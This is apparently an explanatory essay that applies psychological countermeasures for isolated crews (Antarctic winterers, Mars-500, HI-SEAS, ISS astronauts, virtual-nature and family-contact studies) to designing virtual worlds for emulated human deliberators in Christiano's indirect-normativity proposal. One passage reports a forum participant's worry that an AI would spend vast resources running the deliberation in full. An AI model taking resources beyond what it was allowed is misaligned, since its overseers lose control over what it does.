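# Countermeasures for isolated crews applied to designing virtual deliberation environments

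## Why would simulated deliberators need what isolated crews need?

Astronauts, Antarctic winterers and volunteers in sealed habitats live for months in small groups that they cannot easily leave. Some of them grow bored, sleep badly or fall out with one another. Space agencies and polar programmes use the word "countermeasure" for anything they do to prevent, reduce or treat the psychological harm of isolation and confinement. Countermeasures include screening applicants, sending parcels from home, arranging private calls with a psychologist and, more recently, showing crews forests and beaches through a virtual-reality headset.

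Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for modeling a particular person's brain on a computer, in enough detail that the model, called an emulation, would think and behave as that person would. The emulation would perceive and act in a virtual environment, a simulated world that includes a simulated body. Some writers on artificial intelligence have suggested having emulations think for a very long time, alone or in a group, about what humanity should value, so that a powerful AI could act on the answer. An emulation that does this is an emulated deliberator.

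Someone would have to decide what a simulated deliberator's world contains. Research on isolated crews is the closest we have to human evidence for that decision, but no emulation of a person exists, so any conclusion about emulations drawn from crews is an inference.

### What an emulation is

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the diarist's style and opinions but will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood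 memory missing from the diary. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

Crew research is relevant to deliberators only because of this distinction. Suppose a woman grows irritable in the eighth month of confinement because of how her brain responds to monotony and to seeing the same five people. A faithful emulation of her in equivalent surroundings should grow irritable too, since it reproduces the causes as well as the behaviour. The diary model may reproduce the behaviour without the causes. The case that an emulation needs what she needs therefore gets stronger as the emulation becomes more faithful.

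The inference is uncertain because nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation requires. Zanichelli and colleagues note that current models largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole groups of neurons respond and strongly influences mood and arousal. An emulation without it might bear confinement better or worse than the original person. It would also be a less accurate copy, which is a problem if the purpose of consulting it is to learn what that person would conclude.

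Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of several adult fruit fly brains, but no method has yet recorded the activity of nearly all the neurons in any animal's brain at single-spike resolution. Modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain "remains out of reach", according to *A connectomics milestone*, Google Research's announcement of a wiring diagram for the male fruit fly.

### A person, a computer and no deadline

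Paul Christiano, who works on the problem of making AI systems do what people want (AI alignment), gave the idea of emulated deliberation what he believed was its first precise form in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). Indirect normativity is Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for finding out what to value instead of a list of values. Christiano thought his version was an inadequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and claimed only that it would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats.

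He announced the essay in a web forum thread titled *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and his exchange with readers there describes how the definition works. The definition begins with a mathematical description of one specific human brain, found by searching for a model that explains brain-imaging data. It then connects this person to an idealised computer with no limit on memory or running time, such as a formal specification of the programming language Python with unlimited memory. The person thinks, runs whatever programs seem useful, and eventually returns a number. The AI's goal is to make that number high, and the person can define it so that the AI scores well only by doing what the person would want after all that thought.

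The AI does not have to run the deliberation. It can reason about what the person would probably decide, and might infer quite early, for example, that the person would disapprove of torture. One participant in the thread doubted that reasoning alone would be enough in practice and feared that the AI would use vast resources computing the deliberation in full. The deliberators' state of mind affects the answer whether the AI predicts the deliberation or runs it, but running it may also create someone who suffers, which would be a second reason for countermeasures.

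Christiano set no deadline. In an informal example in the essay, the person had a hundred years. In the thread, he was willing to stop any single program that ran for more than, say, a million years, to guard against accidental infinite loops, but he said the person should ultimately be free to run computations of any length.

A reader of the essay thought such a person would not stay sane. If somebody kidnapped a man, shut him in a box and told him to spend the rest of his life on an obvious moral question, he might well grow resentful, develop a mental illness after the first ten years, and answer wrongly out of spite. A copy of his brain in the same situation would feel the same way. The reader also expected the easy fixes to fail. Nobody can simply cut boredom and resentment out of a brain. Entertainment might crowd out the work or alter the man's values, and a promise to end the emulation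 once it had answered would make it brood on its death.

Christiano replied that the picture of a hundred years in a box left out the person's unlimited computing power. The person would probably use it early on to build "an extremely pleasant environment" to work in and to create a community. Its members could be further emulations of the same person, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

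The prediction that an isolated deliberator would build a pleasant environment and a community is a weak answer to concerns about sanity, because it relies on the person whose sanity is in question to design the surroundings. That person would start alone, before either existed. Another participant objected that one person would have to create the others, organise them into a productive society and prevent value drift (a gradual, unintended change in what people care about) in everyone, including the founder, and called this "far too hard for one person". A designer who takes the objection seriously would provide a habitable world and some company from the start, and would then need to know what makes a world habitable over decades.

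The same gap remains in a later account of the proposal. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a forum exchange named after a nickname for the idea, Christiano says the details have changed a great deal, but he keeps the central step of seeing what a person would do in a particular "favorable" environment. Much of the proposal depends on what "favorable" means. The wider idea also persists. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a recent memo that concentrates on nearer-term questions, lists taking part in a "long reflection" as a possible later role for emulations. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity would think its values through before doing anything irreversible.

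### How close is the comparison?

Isolated crews volunteer for demanding jobs, and researchers repeatedly question and test them while they work. Prisoners in solitary confinement are more alone than any astronaut, but they did not volunteer, and nobody asks them to do careful intellectual work.

An isolated crew's situation resembles a deliberator's in the respects that seem likely to cause trouble. A crew member who quarrels with one of five companions has four left and no prospect of meeting anyone new. People at an Antarctic station in midwinter usually can't go home even if they want to, because aircraft can rarely land. Crews also depend on outsiders for supplies, news and, often, each day's schedule, and many crew members come to resent the people who send these. A deliberator would depend on outsiders even to exist. Whoever controlled the hardware could pause an emulation, copy it,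 or restart it from a saved state, which is a stored record of the emulation at one moment. One participant in the thread about Christiano's scheme argued that, for safety, the program should take no input from outside. On this purest reading of the scheme, deliberators would depend entirely on outsiders and have no contact with them.

Some differences between isolated crews and simulated deliberators favour the deliberators. NASA's evidence report *Risk of Adverse Cognitive or Behavioral Changes and Psychiatric Disorders* (Dev, Whiting et al., 2025) identifies radiation, altered gravity, and isolation and confinement as the hazards expected to act together on an astronaut's brain. A virtual environment would need to reproduce only the isolation and confinement. It could also eliminate poor food, disrupted light and sleep, and physical ailments, which the report lists among the contributing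 factors.

Duration is a strong argument on the other side. The longest analogue mission described below, a stay on Earth that reproduces some conditions of spaceflight, lasted 520 days. A hundred years is seventy times as long. Crew members also know when they will go home, whereas a deliberator may have no end date and no home to return to, particularly if the original person is still alive and living there. Christiano raised another, stranger difference, which is that a person who found apparently infinite computers at hand would realise that the situation was hypothetical, and might then think differently about how much people in hypothetical situations matter.

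Simulated deliberators could also experience time at a different rate from people outside. Speed-up is the number of times faster an emulation thinks than a biological person, so the subjective time it experiences equals outside time multiplied by the speed-up. At a speed-up of 1,000, a hundred subjective years would pass in about 37 days, and a deliberator would wait a subjective week for an outside adviser who took ten minutes to answer a question. Messages to and from crews on the way to Mars would take up to about twenty minutes each way, and even this communication delay rules out conversation.

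### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the findings on countermeasures come from a handful of places.

| Site | Crew and stay | Contact and exit |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic stations | A dozen or so people at small bases such as the French-Italian Concordia, more at larger ones; winter-overs, the months when nobody can arrive or leave, last up to nine months | Satellite links; evacuation very difficult |
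| Mars-500 | Six men in sealed modules in Moscow for 520 days, 2010–2011 | Delayed messages for most of the stay; volunteers could withdraw |
| HI-SEAS | Usually six people in a dome on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Loa, for four months to a year | Delayed messages; outings in mock spacesuits; volunteers could withdraw |
| HERA | Four people in a NASA habitat in Houston, for up to 45 days | Delayed messages in some missions; volunteers can withdraw |
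| International Space Station | Usually seven people in orbit, for about six months | Live calls; a docked spacecraft can bring the crew home within hours |

Each site is a poor match for a different reason. Space station crews face real danger, but they experience weightlessness and radiation as well as confinement, so a change in mood has several possible causes. The habitats in Moscow, Hawaii and Houston remove most of that confusion, but their volunteers know that help is just outside. Antarctic winterers cannot leave, which makes them the best match on that point, but they can usually walk outside and, at the larger bases, avoid a colleague for days.

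People in these places mostly cope. Dev and colleagues report no behavioural emergency during spaceflight to date and a fairly low rate of behavioural health problems on missions of up to six months in low Earth orbit, though milder disturbances of mood and anxiety have occurred. They also conclude, partly from expert opinion and anecdote, that problems become more likely on longer missions and farther from Earth. NASA's psychiatrists and psychologists judge the present measures adequate for six months on the station, but the agency's inspector general found in 2015 that NASA had no validated strategy for reducing any of the behavioural risks of a Mars mission. A simulated deliberator's stay would last far longer than a Mars mission, and the reassuring evidence comes from much shorter ones.

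### Three routes to the same end

A countermeasure can change the environment, strengthen the person, or help people cope and recover. Larger private cabins, better lighting and more interesting work change the environment. Training in handling stress strengthens the person, and selection gets a similar result by choosing people who already handle it well. Calls to family, talks with a psychologist and an hour in a virtual forest help people recover from strain without much changing the habitat or the character of its occupants.

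The division fits the causes that Dev and colleagues identify, which they sort into internal factors, such as personality, hardiness and emotional regulation, and external ones, such as the habitat, monotony, job design and lack of family support. Teamwork, workload and leadership can help or harm people, and seeing Earth from orbit appears to benefit astronauts. A designer who removed every source of strain from a virtual environment might therefore also remove some of what keeps people well.

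For emulations, the three routes would differ greatly in effort and risk. Changing the environment would mean editing a simulated world. Strengthening the person could mean editing the brain, and so altering the judgement that the deliberation is meant to draw on.

### What the studies measure

NASA's operational psychologists define an adverse behavioural change as any decline in mood, cognition, morale or dealings with other people that harms readiness or performance. Researchers measure these changes with a fairly standard set of instruments. They measure affect, or momentary feeling, with questionnaires on which people rate how well words such as "enthusiastic" or "nervous" describe them. Positive and negative affect are scored separately because a bored person can be low on both. Researchers measure stress with other questionnaires and often by testing saliva for the hormone cortisol.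 They usually measure attention with the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person watches a screen for several minutes and presses a button as soon as a signal appears; slow responses count as lapses. None of these instruments measures good judgement, which a deliberator would be there to provide.

The crews are also very small. Suppose six people complete a stress questionnaire after a month with a countermeasure and again after a month without it. Researchers would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold only if the average change were at least about 1.4 times the standard deviation of the individual changes. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect. If only three of the six received the countermeasure, the difference between the two groups would have to be about three standard deviations. Detecting a medium effect of 0.5, which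 would be well worth having, would require 34 people even in the more efficient design where everyone tries both conditions.

Pooling data from several crews provides less information than studying the same number of unrelated people. Crewmates share a commander, equipment failures and one another's bad moods, so their scores tend to move together. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each crew and *ρ* is the correlation between crewmates' responses. With crews of six and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 2.5, so 36 people in six crews provide about as much information as 14 unrelated people. Daily questionnaires make each person's average more precise but do not increase the number of people sampled.

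Timing also makes results hard to interpret, because a crew that receives its countermeasure in the last month of a mission is about to go home. Someone who has just viewed a virtual forest through a headset also knows which treatment the researchers hope will work. Since most crew members are healthy to begin with, their scores have little room to improve, and a study of a single crew that finds no benefit is weak evidence that the countermeasure does nothing. Any striking benefit should be replicated in a second crew before anyone designs a virtual environment around it.

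## Does virtual nature help people in confinement?

Crews in sealed habitats can't go for a walk in the woods, so researchers have tried showing them nature in virtual reality. A crew member usually spends about a quarter of an hour in a headset, looking around a beach, a forest or a stretch of countryside. People often report less negative feeling straight afterwards. The trials so far do not establish that regular sessions keep a crew well over months or help confined people think better, and both would matter to anyone planning decades of deliberation.

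### Why a forest might help

The method draws on two theories from environmental psychology. One, Rachel and Stephen Kaplan's attention restoration theory, concerns directed attention, the effort of concentrating on something that does not hold one's interest by itself, such as a column of figures. According to the theory, directed attention tires with use and recovers in places with certain qualities. *Relaxation with Immersive Natural Scenes Presented Using Virtual Reality* (Anderson, Mayer and colleagues, 2017) lists "being away" (distance from everyday concerns), "fascination" (interest that takes no effort) and "extent" (enough scope to occupy the mind). Waves on a beach, for example, hold a person's interest without effort, so directed attention can recover. The place must also suit what the person wants to do there, which Stephen Kaplan called compatibility.

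Roger Ulrich proposed stress recovery theory, in which an unthreatening natural scene calms people emotionally and physically within minutes, before they have consciously thought about it. He thought this happens because human ancestors benefited from relaxing where they found water, plants and no danger.

The Kaplans' theory predicts that people will do better on tests of attention and memory after time in nature, while Ulrich's predicts that their distress, pulse and sweating will fall. The theories could both be true, but the Kaplans' matters more for a simulated deliberator because years of hard thinking would require a lot of directed attention. If their theory holds for emulations, it also suggests that a permanent forest would be a mistake. "Being away" depends on contrast, so a deliberator who already lived and worked among virtual trees would get no relief from visiting them.

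*Proposing a Framework for the Restorative Effects of Nature through Conditioning* offers a rival account that puts more weight on personal history. It argues that almost any place could in principle restore people who associate it with rest, although innate dispositions favour nature. Part of the evidence comes from a hospital isolation room redecorated to look like a traditional home. People who stayed there had lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than people in the control conditions, and the drop was largest among those who arrived with high levels. On this account, a designer would need to know which places a particular person associates with rest, and a standard forest might do little for someone who had only ever relaxed in cafés.

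### A beach, Ireland and some empty classrooms

Anderson and colleagues tested 18 adults in a hospital laboratory. Each did two minutes of mental arithmetic while an experimenter called out the time remaining, then watched a 15-minute film through a headset. They did this three times, watching films of the Irish countryside, Australian beaches and empty classrooms in varying order. The dull classrooms were a fairer comparison than the city streets used in many earlier experiments, because streets may be stressful in themselves and so exaggerate the benefit of nature.

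The experimenters measured arousal by skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. By the end of the two nature films, it was 0.59 and 0.52 microsiemens below its level before the experiment. By the end of the classroom film, it was 0.32 above. Only the beach film differed significantly from the classroom film, but its viewers also lay on a lounge chair beside a heat lamp while soothing music played, so the scenery may not explain the whole difference.

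Mood changed less. Negative affect, on a scale from 10 to 50, fell by 1.2 and 1.1 points after the two nature films and by 0.4 after the film of empty classrooms. The falls after the nature films were statistically significant and the fall after the classroom film was just short of significance (P = 0.07), but a direct comparison of the three films found no significant difference (P = 0.13). The mood scores alone therefore do not show that the nature films improved mood more than the classroom film. Positive affect did not rise after any film, and it fell after the classroom film, which many viewers found boring or frustrating.

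Personal taste made a clearer difference to mood. Ten people preferred Ireland and eight preferred the beaches. Negative affect was 2.4 points lower than at the start of the experiment after a person's favourite nature film, and 1.8 points lower after the other one. Skin conductance showed no such gap. It isn't certain that preference caused the difference in mood, because people ranked the films at the end and some may have picked whichever one had left them feeling better.

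### At bases, in habitats and at sea

The same laboratory then tested headsets with people in real confinement. Anderson, Stankovic and colleagues reported in 2023 on 43 people at Alert, a Canadian military station in the Arctic, and at HI-SEAS, the dome on Mauna Loa. According to a 2025 review by Sharp, Kelson and colleagues, *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space*, people rated nature scenes as more restorative than the alternatives, but their mood scores did not differ significantly between scenes. These findings are compatible because the restoration questionnaire measures how far a scene felt like an escape and held the viewer's interest, and someone can agree that it did both without feeling better afterwards.

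Reactions at the two sites were very different, with the HI-SEAS crews of six finding the headset more useful than people at Alert did. The station at Alert housed up to 120 people and had a gym and a cinema. Interest in the headset faded there, and people asked for scenes with other people, animals and some action. Virtual nature seems to be most useful when people have little else to do. A deliberator whose virtual environment already offered company, entertainment and places to go would be more like the people at Alert, and might get little from a forest film.

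Crews in simulated missions valued virtual reality for emotions and experiences that the habitat could not provide, according to interviews reported in *Autonomous psychological support for isolation and confinement* (Lyons, Slaughenhaupt and colleagues, 2020). They also wanted a wider range of material. When they could use the equipment as they liked, they downloaded games to play with one another, and one person wished for videos of family or familiar places. Pochwatko and colleagues (2023) studied five people on a 14-day simulated mission, who called the nature scenes boring. Interactive scenes did more to relieve their fatigue and related complaints, but the researchers worried that such stimulating material might be too much for people already under constant observation and heavy workloads.

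The most systematic study of what people like, *Virtual reality-based sensory stimulation preferences at Amundsen-Scott South Pole station in Antarctica* (Thoolen, Watson and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 kinds of stimulation on 25 people at the end of a winter-over. These varied the device (headset or laptop), the scene (nature or city), the length (four or ten minutes) and whether temperature cues accompanied the pictures. Participants generally preferred the longer nature scenes, but they differed enough for the researchers to recommend a personalised approach. This comparison is much better at showing which kind people prefer than at showing whether any of them is better than ten minutes of rest alone. The participants were also about to go home, which may have lifted their mood.

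In *Twelve-Day Space Station Isolation Simulation* (2025), Jiang, Foing and colleagues randomly assigned 30 people with mild depression in a simulated space station to conventional treatment, either alone or with virtual nature therapy. After 12 days, the group with virtual nature had improved more on a scale of anxiety and depression and on a questionnaire on positive and negative affect. Scores on a third questionnaire, the only one devoted wholly to depressive symptoms, did not change markedly. The added sessions also brought novelty and something to look forward to, either of which could improve a confined person's mood regardless of what the headset showed.

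### Four sessions on a warship

*The scent of serenity* (Abbott, Russell and colleagues, 2026) tested virtual nature on a US Navy warship during two weeks at sea. The researchers enrolled 29 sailors and used block randomisation to assign them to a headset alone, a headset with scents or no treatment. Six dropped out because of their duties, which left five with the headset alone, eight with the headset and scents, and ten untreated. Sailors in both headset groups had four 15-minute sessions in which they could explore a garden, a forest or a beach. For the scent group, a nearby machine released smells that matched their position in the scene, such as wet ground near water.

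In the scent group, average negative affect fell from 16.4 at the first assessment to 13.9 after the sessions, a large drop of 1.3 standard deviations. In the group without scents, where only four people had usable data, it fell from 18.3 to 16.6, which was not statistically significant. The two falls, of 2.5 and 1.7 points, are too similar for groups of this size to show that the scents had an effect.

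The comparison is also weak because the treated sailors gave their first answers at an ordinary assessment, days before the sessions began, and their later answers immediately after a break from their duties. The untreated sailors had no such break and did not fill in a matching questionnaire. The break alone might have had the same effect as the virtual forest.

Abbott and colleagues detected no lasting improvement. In weekly assessments, mood and stress followed similar courses in all three groups. The sailors also took ten cognitive tests, which yielded 19 scores for speed and accuracy. Only one score changed differently between groups over the fortnight, about as many as chance would produce. Equipment problems may partly explain the lack of lasting improvement, since a weak replacement laptop caused lag and intermittent sound. Still, all 11 sailors who gave feedback on the headset said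 they would use it again, and ten thought it had helped them in some way.

A larger study, *Effects of multisensory virtual reality nature on affect, presence, and restorativeness*, suggests a longer benefit. It followed 51 people over two weeks, also using garden, forest and beach scenes. Negative affect fell immediately and stayed lower in both headset groups, with or without added smells, wind and warmth. How restorative people found a session depended more on the scene than on the extra sensations, which sometimes spoiled the experience when they were too strong or did not match the scene.

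Other evidence better supports engaging several senses. In a laboratory study described in the Max Planck Society's *Virtual forest bathing alleviates stress*, more than 130 people looked at upsetting images and then entered a virtual forest. Those who got the sights, sounds and scents together improved more in mood and felt more connected with nature than those who got only one of them. Multisensory scenes seem worth having if their parts agree, which should be easier to achieve in a virtual environment that computes sight, smell and temperature from one model of the world than on a ship with a scent machine and a failing laptop.

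### Headsets on the space station

Astronauts on the International Space Station have had a commercial headset, the VIVE Focus 3, since 2023. According to *ISS Astronauts using HTC’s VIVE Focus 3 VR headset* (2024), a report of the manufacturer's announcement on the trade site Auganix, the headset was originally meant to support astronauts' mental health, and the crew later began using it during exercise. With it, the Danish astronaut Andreas Mogensen could pedal an exercise bike along five familiar routes, including one in Copenhagen. In *Why a VR headset on the ISS 'really makes a difference'*, on Space.com, he calls this one of his absolute favourite activities on board.

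Mogensen's enthusiasm is encouraging, but he is one person and he was exercising at the time. A small experiment on the ground helps separate the effect of the headset from that of the exercise. Keller and colleagues had five men row for half an hour, six days a week, for two weeks with a headset and two weeks without. Sharp and colleagues report that the men's negative affect gradually rose when they rowed without the headset, and that in one of the training conditions they were also more fatigued without it. Virtual scenery may be most useful during something a crew member has to do every day anyway.

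### Nineteen studies, too varied to pool

Sharp and colleagues searched for all studies published up to April 2024 that used virtual reality or artificial intelligence to improve mood in space or in similar isolation. They kept 19 of the 3,390 records they found, and all 19 were about virtual reality. None included an astronaut, none met the reviewers' criteria for a randomised controlled trial, and only eight reported on people living in confinement. Six of those eight came from HI-SEAS, and some of the six describe the same few people.

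Researchers had also used headsets for very different purposes: relaxing people, rehearsing a fire on the space station, letting people meet relatives, comparing cabin designs and making rowing more interesting. An average across these uses would mean little, so Sharp and colleagues advise against a meta-analysis, which would statistically pool results.

The review nonetheless concludes that virtual reality can generally be a fast, effective, safe and engaging tool. The evidence it cites is weaker than it sounds. All 16 studies that reported significance tests found at least one significant change in mood or emotion, but most of them measured many outcomes. A study that tests ten unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 per cent threshold has a 40 per cent chance of at least one positive result even if the treatment does nothing. The review also reports effect sizes of up to three standard deviations,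 but these come from the fire drills. The largest measures how much more stressful people found a severe virtual fire than a mild one, so it isn't evidence that virtual reality relieves stress.

The evidence for safety is stronger. Sharp and colleagues found no harm except cybersickness, a form of motion sickness that made 13 people withdraw from one of the fire-drill studies. It occurs when people see movement that their inner ears do not detect. An emulation should not experience it if its simulated eyes and inner ears receive consistent signals.

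### Real woods and virtual ones

A crew has no access to real nature beyond a greenhouse, so the practical question for them is whether virtual nature is better than none. A designer of virtual environments has more reason to ask how it compares with real nature, because if virtual nature were always much worse, a deliberator could never have something that most people on Earth take for granted.

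Real nature improves mood more than virtual nature does. Browning, Shipley and colleagues (2020) combined experiments comparing the two in *An Actual Natural Setting Improves Mood Better Than Its Virtual Counterpart*. *The Benefits of Nature-Based Solutions to Psychological Health*, an editorial that discusses the meta-analysis, reports that it used six studies, with simulations ranging from looking at pictures to walking on a treadmill in front of a nature video. Because the simulations varied so much, the meta-analysis can't show how good a simulation has to be, and some of them, such as photographs, are weak substitutes for real nature.

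Kahn, Friedman and colleagues (2008) put 90 participants in an office: 30 with a window onto a natural scene, 30 with a plasma screen showing live high-definition video of nearly the same scene, and 30 with a blank wall. After mild stress, heart rate recovered better in front of the window than in front of the wall. The screen did no better than the wall. But a flat screen lacks depth, and its view does not shift when the viewer moves. *Brief virtual nature exposure and acute stress* reports inconclusive results and suggests that two-dimensional nature may be too weak, and that a headset or a real visit might be necessary.

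Headsets narrow the gap between simulated and real nature. In *Can Simulated Nature Support Mental Health?* (2020), Matthew Browning, who also led the meta-analysis, and his colleagues compared people beside a stream in an oak-hickory forest with people who watched a six-minute, 360-degree video of the same spot. Positive affect rose outdoors, held steady in the headset and fell in an indoor control group. It also fell after the classroom scenes in Anderson's laboratory. A virtual forest may protect people from the dullness of a bare room without lifting their mood as a real forest does.

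In some comparisons, virtual nature did about as well as real nature. *Effects of a Virtual Reality–Based Natural Environment Intervention on Attention and Mood* reports a randomised trial in which 120 older adults visited virtual nature, real nature or an urban setting. Positive affect improved by 2.8 points more after virtual nature than after the urban setting, and by 3.9 points more after real nature. Only virtual nature improved negative affect significantly more than the urban setting did. Heart rate and blood pressure did not differ between the groups. In an experiment by Mattila and colleagues, 100 people judged a computer-generated forest to be as restorative as real ones and more fascinating. But *Spending time in a forest vs. a virtual forest simulation* found that a real forest did more for highly sensitive people than a video, and *Restorative benefits of multisensory experiences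 in a classical Chinese garden* found that a real garden did better than a silent, static virtual copy.

The remaining gap has two possible explanations, with different consequences for emulations. The simulations may fall short because they leave out things like wind, smell and uneven ground. An emulation would sense everything through simulation, including its desk and colleagues, so a sufficiently detailed forest could seem as real to it as anything else. Alternatively, people may benefit less from a forest when they know that nothing in it is alive, and better rendering would not change what a deliberator knew. None of these experiments shows which explanation is right. An experimenter could try to find out by showing people the same scene and telling half of them that it was a live view and the other half that it was computer-generated.

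### Better thinking, and longer stays

The most favorable result for thinking comes from a study of students and others who were not confined. In *Effects of exposure to immersive computer-generated virtual nature and control environments* (Mostajeran, Fischer and colleagues, 2023), 27 people took two ten-minute rides in a virtual cart, one through a forest and the other past cylinders, spheres and blocks that replaced the trees, rocks and bushes. They did better after the forest ride on two tests, connecting numbered circles against the clock and repeating strings of digits.

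The forest scenery may not fully explain the better results. Only the forest had birdsong, and the ride past the shapes made people feel sicker. The researchers also took no measurements beforehand, so the forest may have helped or the shapes may have done harm. Earlier experiments that Mostajeran and colleagues review had mixed results. One found a 14 per cent improvement in short-term memory after time in a virtual office with greenery, another found slower responses after time in a similar office, and others found no change in arithmetic or sustained attention.

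Neither of the two-week studies found a consistent cognitive benefit. Both tested people about once a week, so the researchers could have missed a short improvement after each session. Such an improvement would still be useful to a deliberator, who could take a walk before working on a difficult problem. But the benefit would be modest, and the tests measured quick, simple tasks such as remembering digits, which have little to do with weighing the interests of future generations.

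There is even less evidence on long-term use. The finding in *Daily Exposure to Virtual Nature Reduces Symptoms of Anxiety in College Students* (2023) comes from a randomised trial of 40 American students, but they could go outside whenever they wanted. *Effects of video-based natural restorative environments on mental health*, a systematic review, includes one three-week programme whose participants reported no restoration at first but some at a later follow-up. The HI-SEAS studies of nature scenes ran for months, but they had no comparison group without the scenes.

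The most likely problem is repetition. A deliberator who took one session a day for the hundred years in Christiano's example would take about 36,500, compared with the sailors' four. Interest faded at Alert within a single posting. In one HI-SEAS study of virtual meetings with family, the crew found the system easier to use over time but felt less present in it. A participant in an earlier trial of scented scenes found a virtual landscape boring on a return visit. White, Stankovic and colleagues (2025), in *Sensory-Based Alterations and Countermeasures in Spaceflight and Spaceflight Analogs*, consider personalised, multisensory methods the most promising, and personal choice would at least spare a deliberator decades of scenes chosen to suit someone else. Researchers could separately test whether a steady supply of new places would keep the benefit going by giving half of a winter crew fresh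 scenes every week and the other half the same few all season.

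## How much does contact with home help a crew?

Astronauts on the International Space Station have a good connection to Earth and value it highly. It is difficult to find out whether this contact keeps them well, because researchers can hardly cut off one crew's calls home to compare it with another crew. The closest evidence comes from questionnaires in sealed habitats and experiments with delayed messages. In the questionnaires, support from crewmates held up better over the months than support from outside. Few of the experiments involved family calls.

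### Phone calls and parcels

NASA's astronauts have regular private video calls with their families at home. They can also phone friends and relatives over the internet whenever the station has satellite coverage, and they often use email. Dev and colleagues report that NASA's operational psychology group also sends parcels of favourite foods and other items that the astronaut, family and friends have picked, and updates a personal web page of news, videos and photographs twice a week. Astronauts sometimes get to talk to an actor, politician or author who particularly interests them. Four or five members of the group look after each astronaut and their family during a flight.

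*Prospects for Psychological Support in Interplanetary Expeditions* (Gushin, Ryumin and colleagues, 2021) explains the reasoning behind the Russian support programme, whose principles NASA's support follows. A cosmonaut's compulsory conversations with mission control multiply in the first days of a flight, while conversations with family and friends become fewer and shorter. A cosmonaut can therefore talk to Earth all day and still be lonely. The paper reports that crews feel increasingly lonely and detached from their families, which sometimes harms their family life.

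Parcels seem to help too. Cosmonauts and volunteers in long confinement experiments report better mood and more motivation after receiving personal parcels. Dev and colleagues note that the crew in a simulated stay on the Russian space station Mir was less anxious and tense after extra supplies arrived. Those supplies provided entertainment and more varied food as well as a link to the outside, so the link may not explain the improvement. A crew bound for Mars couldn't receive deliveries, but it could carry parcels from home and open them months later.

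### What isolated people write about

Stuster (2010), in *Behavioral Issues Associated With Long Duration Space Expeditions*, analysed journals that NASA astronauts kept for the study during six-month stays on the space station. He sorted the entries into 24 categories, and outside communications ranked second, after work. Dev and colleagues quote one astronaut who wrote that the phone "makes me feel closer to home" and another who called it "the most rewarding tool here".

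The quotations are better evidence than the ranking, because Stuster's category includes messages from mission control as well as from family and friends, and an angry entry counts as much as a happy one. He also describes an earlier analysis of nine diaries that leaders and doctors kept at French research stations in Antarctica and on islands in the southern Indian Ocean. Outside communications ranked second there too, this time behind relations within the group. Isolated people clearly think a great deal about contact with the outside world, but that doesn't establish that more of it would make them happier.

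Contact with home can give crew members somebody outside the crew to complain to. Dev and colleagues suggest that a crew sometimes gets on better if its members take their frustrations to friends, family or colleagues on the ground. This only works if the conversation is private. One astronaut was glad to have vented in a journal rather than by email, which might have ended a career.

### Support over 45 to 240 days

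Dev and colleagues call the role of family and social support in analogue missions "largely understudied", even though NASA relies heavily on such support. Bell, Anderson and colleagues (2025) provide some of the missing data in *Social support from different sources and its relationship with stress*. They followed 64 people: 52 on 45-day missions in HERA, NASA's habitat in Houston, and 12 on two missions of 120 and 240 days in the SIRIUS series in Moscow.

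Every ten to twenty days, the participants rated how often they received six kinds of support, including advice, affection and someone to listen. Total scores could range from 6 to 42. Forty-four participants rated four sources of support separately. The last column of the table shows Bell and colleagues' estimate of the daily change, multiplied by 100.

| Source of support | Average score | Estimated fall over 100 days |
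|---|---|---|
| Crewmates | 34.7 | 1.4 |
| Family, friends and colleagues | 33.4 | 3.4 |
| The organisation running the mission | 27.3 | 3.2 |
| The public | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Support from the public fell fastest, and the few rises may have followed public events the crew took part in. Support from crewmates fell least, but the gap between crewmates and family is small. Bell and colleagues' model compares each source with the public, so it does not test whether support from crewmates lasted better than support from family.

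The high score for family is surprising given how little contact most of these people had. Thirty-two of the 44 were in HERA, where they could speak or write to their families once a week, without video. Perhaps people feel supported as long as they are sure that somebody at home cares about them, and a weekly call is enough to keep them sure of that for 45 days. Bell and colleagues suggest that the decline could reflect a growing distance between the crew and people at home, which might be worse on a mission to Mars.

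In the 120-day mission, support from family declined while support from crewmates grew, as if one were replacing the other. The 240-day crew showed no such clear pattern. Each crew had six people, so the difference could be due to the individuals in them.

Participants rated their stress from 0 to 100 in the mornings and evenings, and on average it declined slightly as the missions went on, even though support fell. Their overall level of support was unrelated to their stress. Support from crewmates was related to it, at least in the evening, when ten more points of support went with about four points less stress. Bell and colleagues report this test only for crewmates, so family support may have been just as useful. They also point out that people rated their support in the afternoon or evening, close to the time of the evening stress rating. A bad day could have lowered the support rating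 and raised the stress rating.

More time with crewmates does not necessarily mean more support from them. Cantisani (2026), in *Social interactions in isolated confined and extreme environments*, followed 12 people through ten months at Concordia, the French-Italian station in Antarctica. They completed four rounds of questionnaires and wore sensors that recorded when they were close together. Loneliness and conflict rose over the winter, while cohesion and individual performance declined. More close-range contact was associated with more conflict, more paranoid thoughts and worse performance. The sensors could not distinguish a friendly chat from an argument, so the contact may have caused the conflict or been part of it.

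Bell and colleagues cite earlier Antarctic research in which people who were in low spirits or on bad terms with others were poor sources of support. If so, a crew having a difficult winter will run short of support just when its members most need it. That is a good reason to keep them in contact with people at home, who are not under the same strain.

### The right person for the problem

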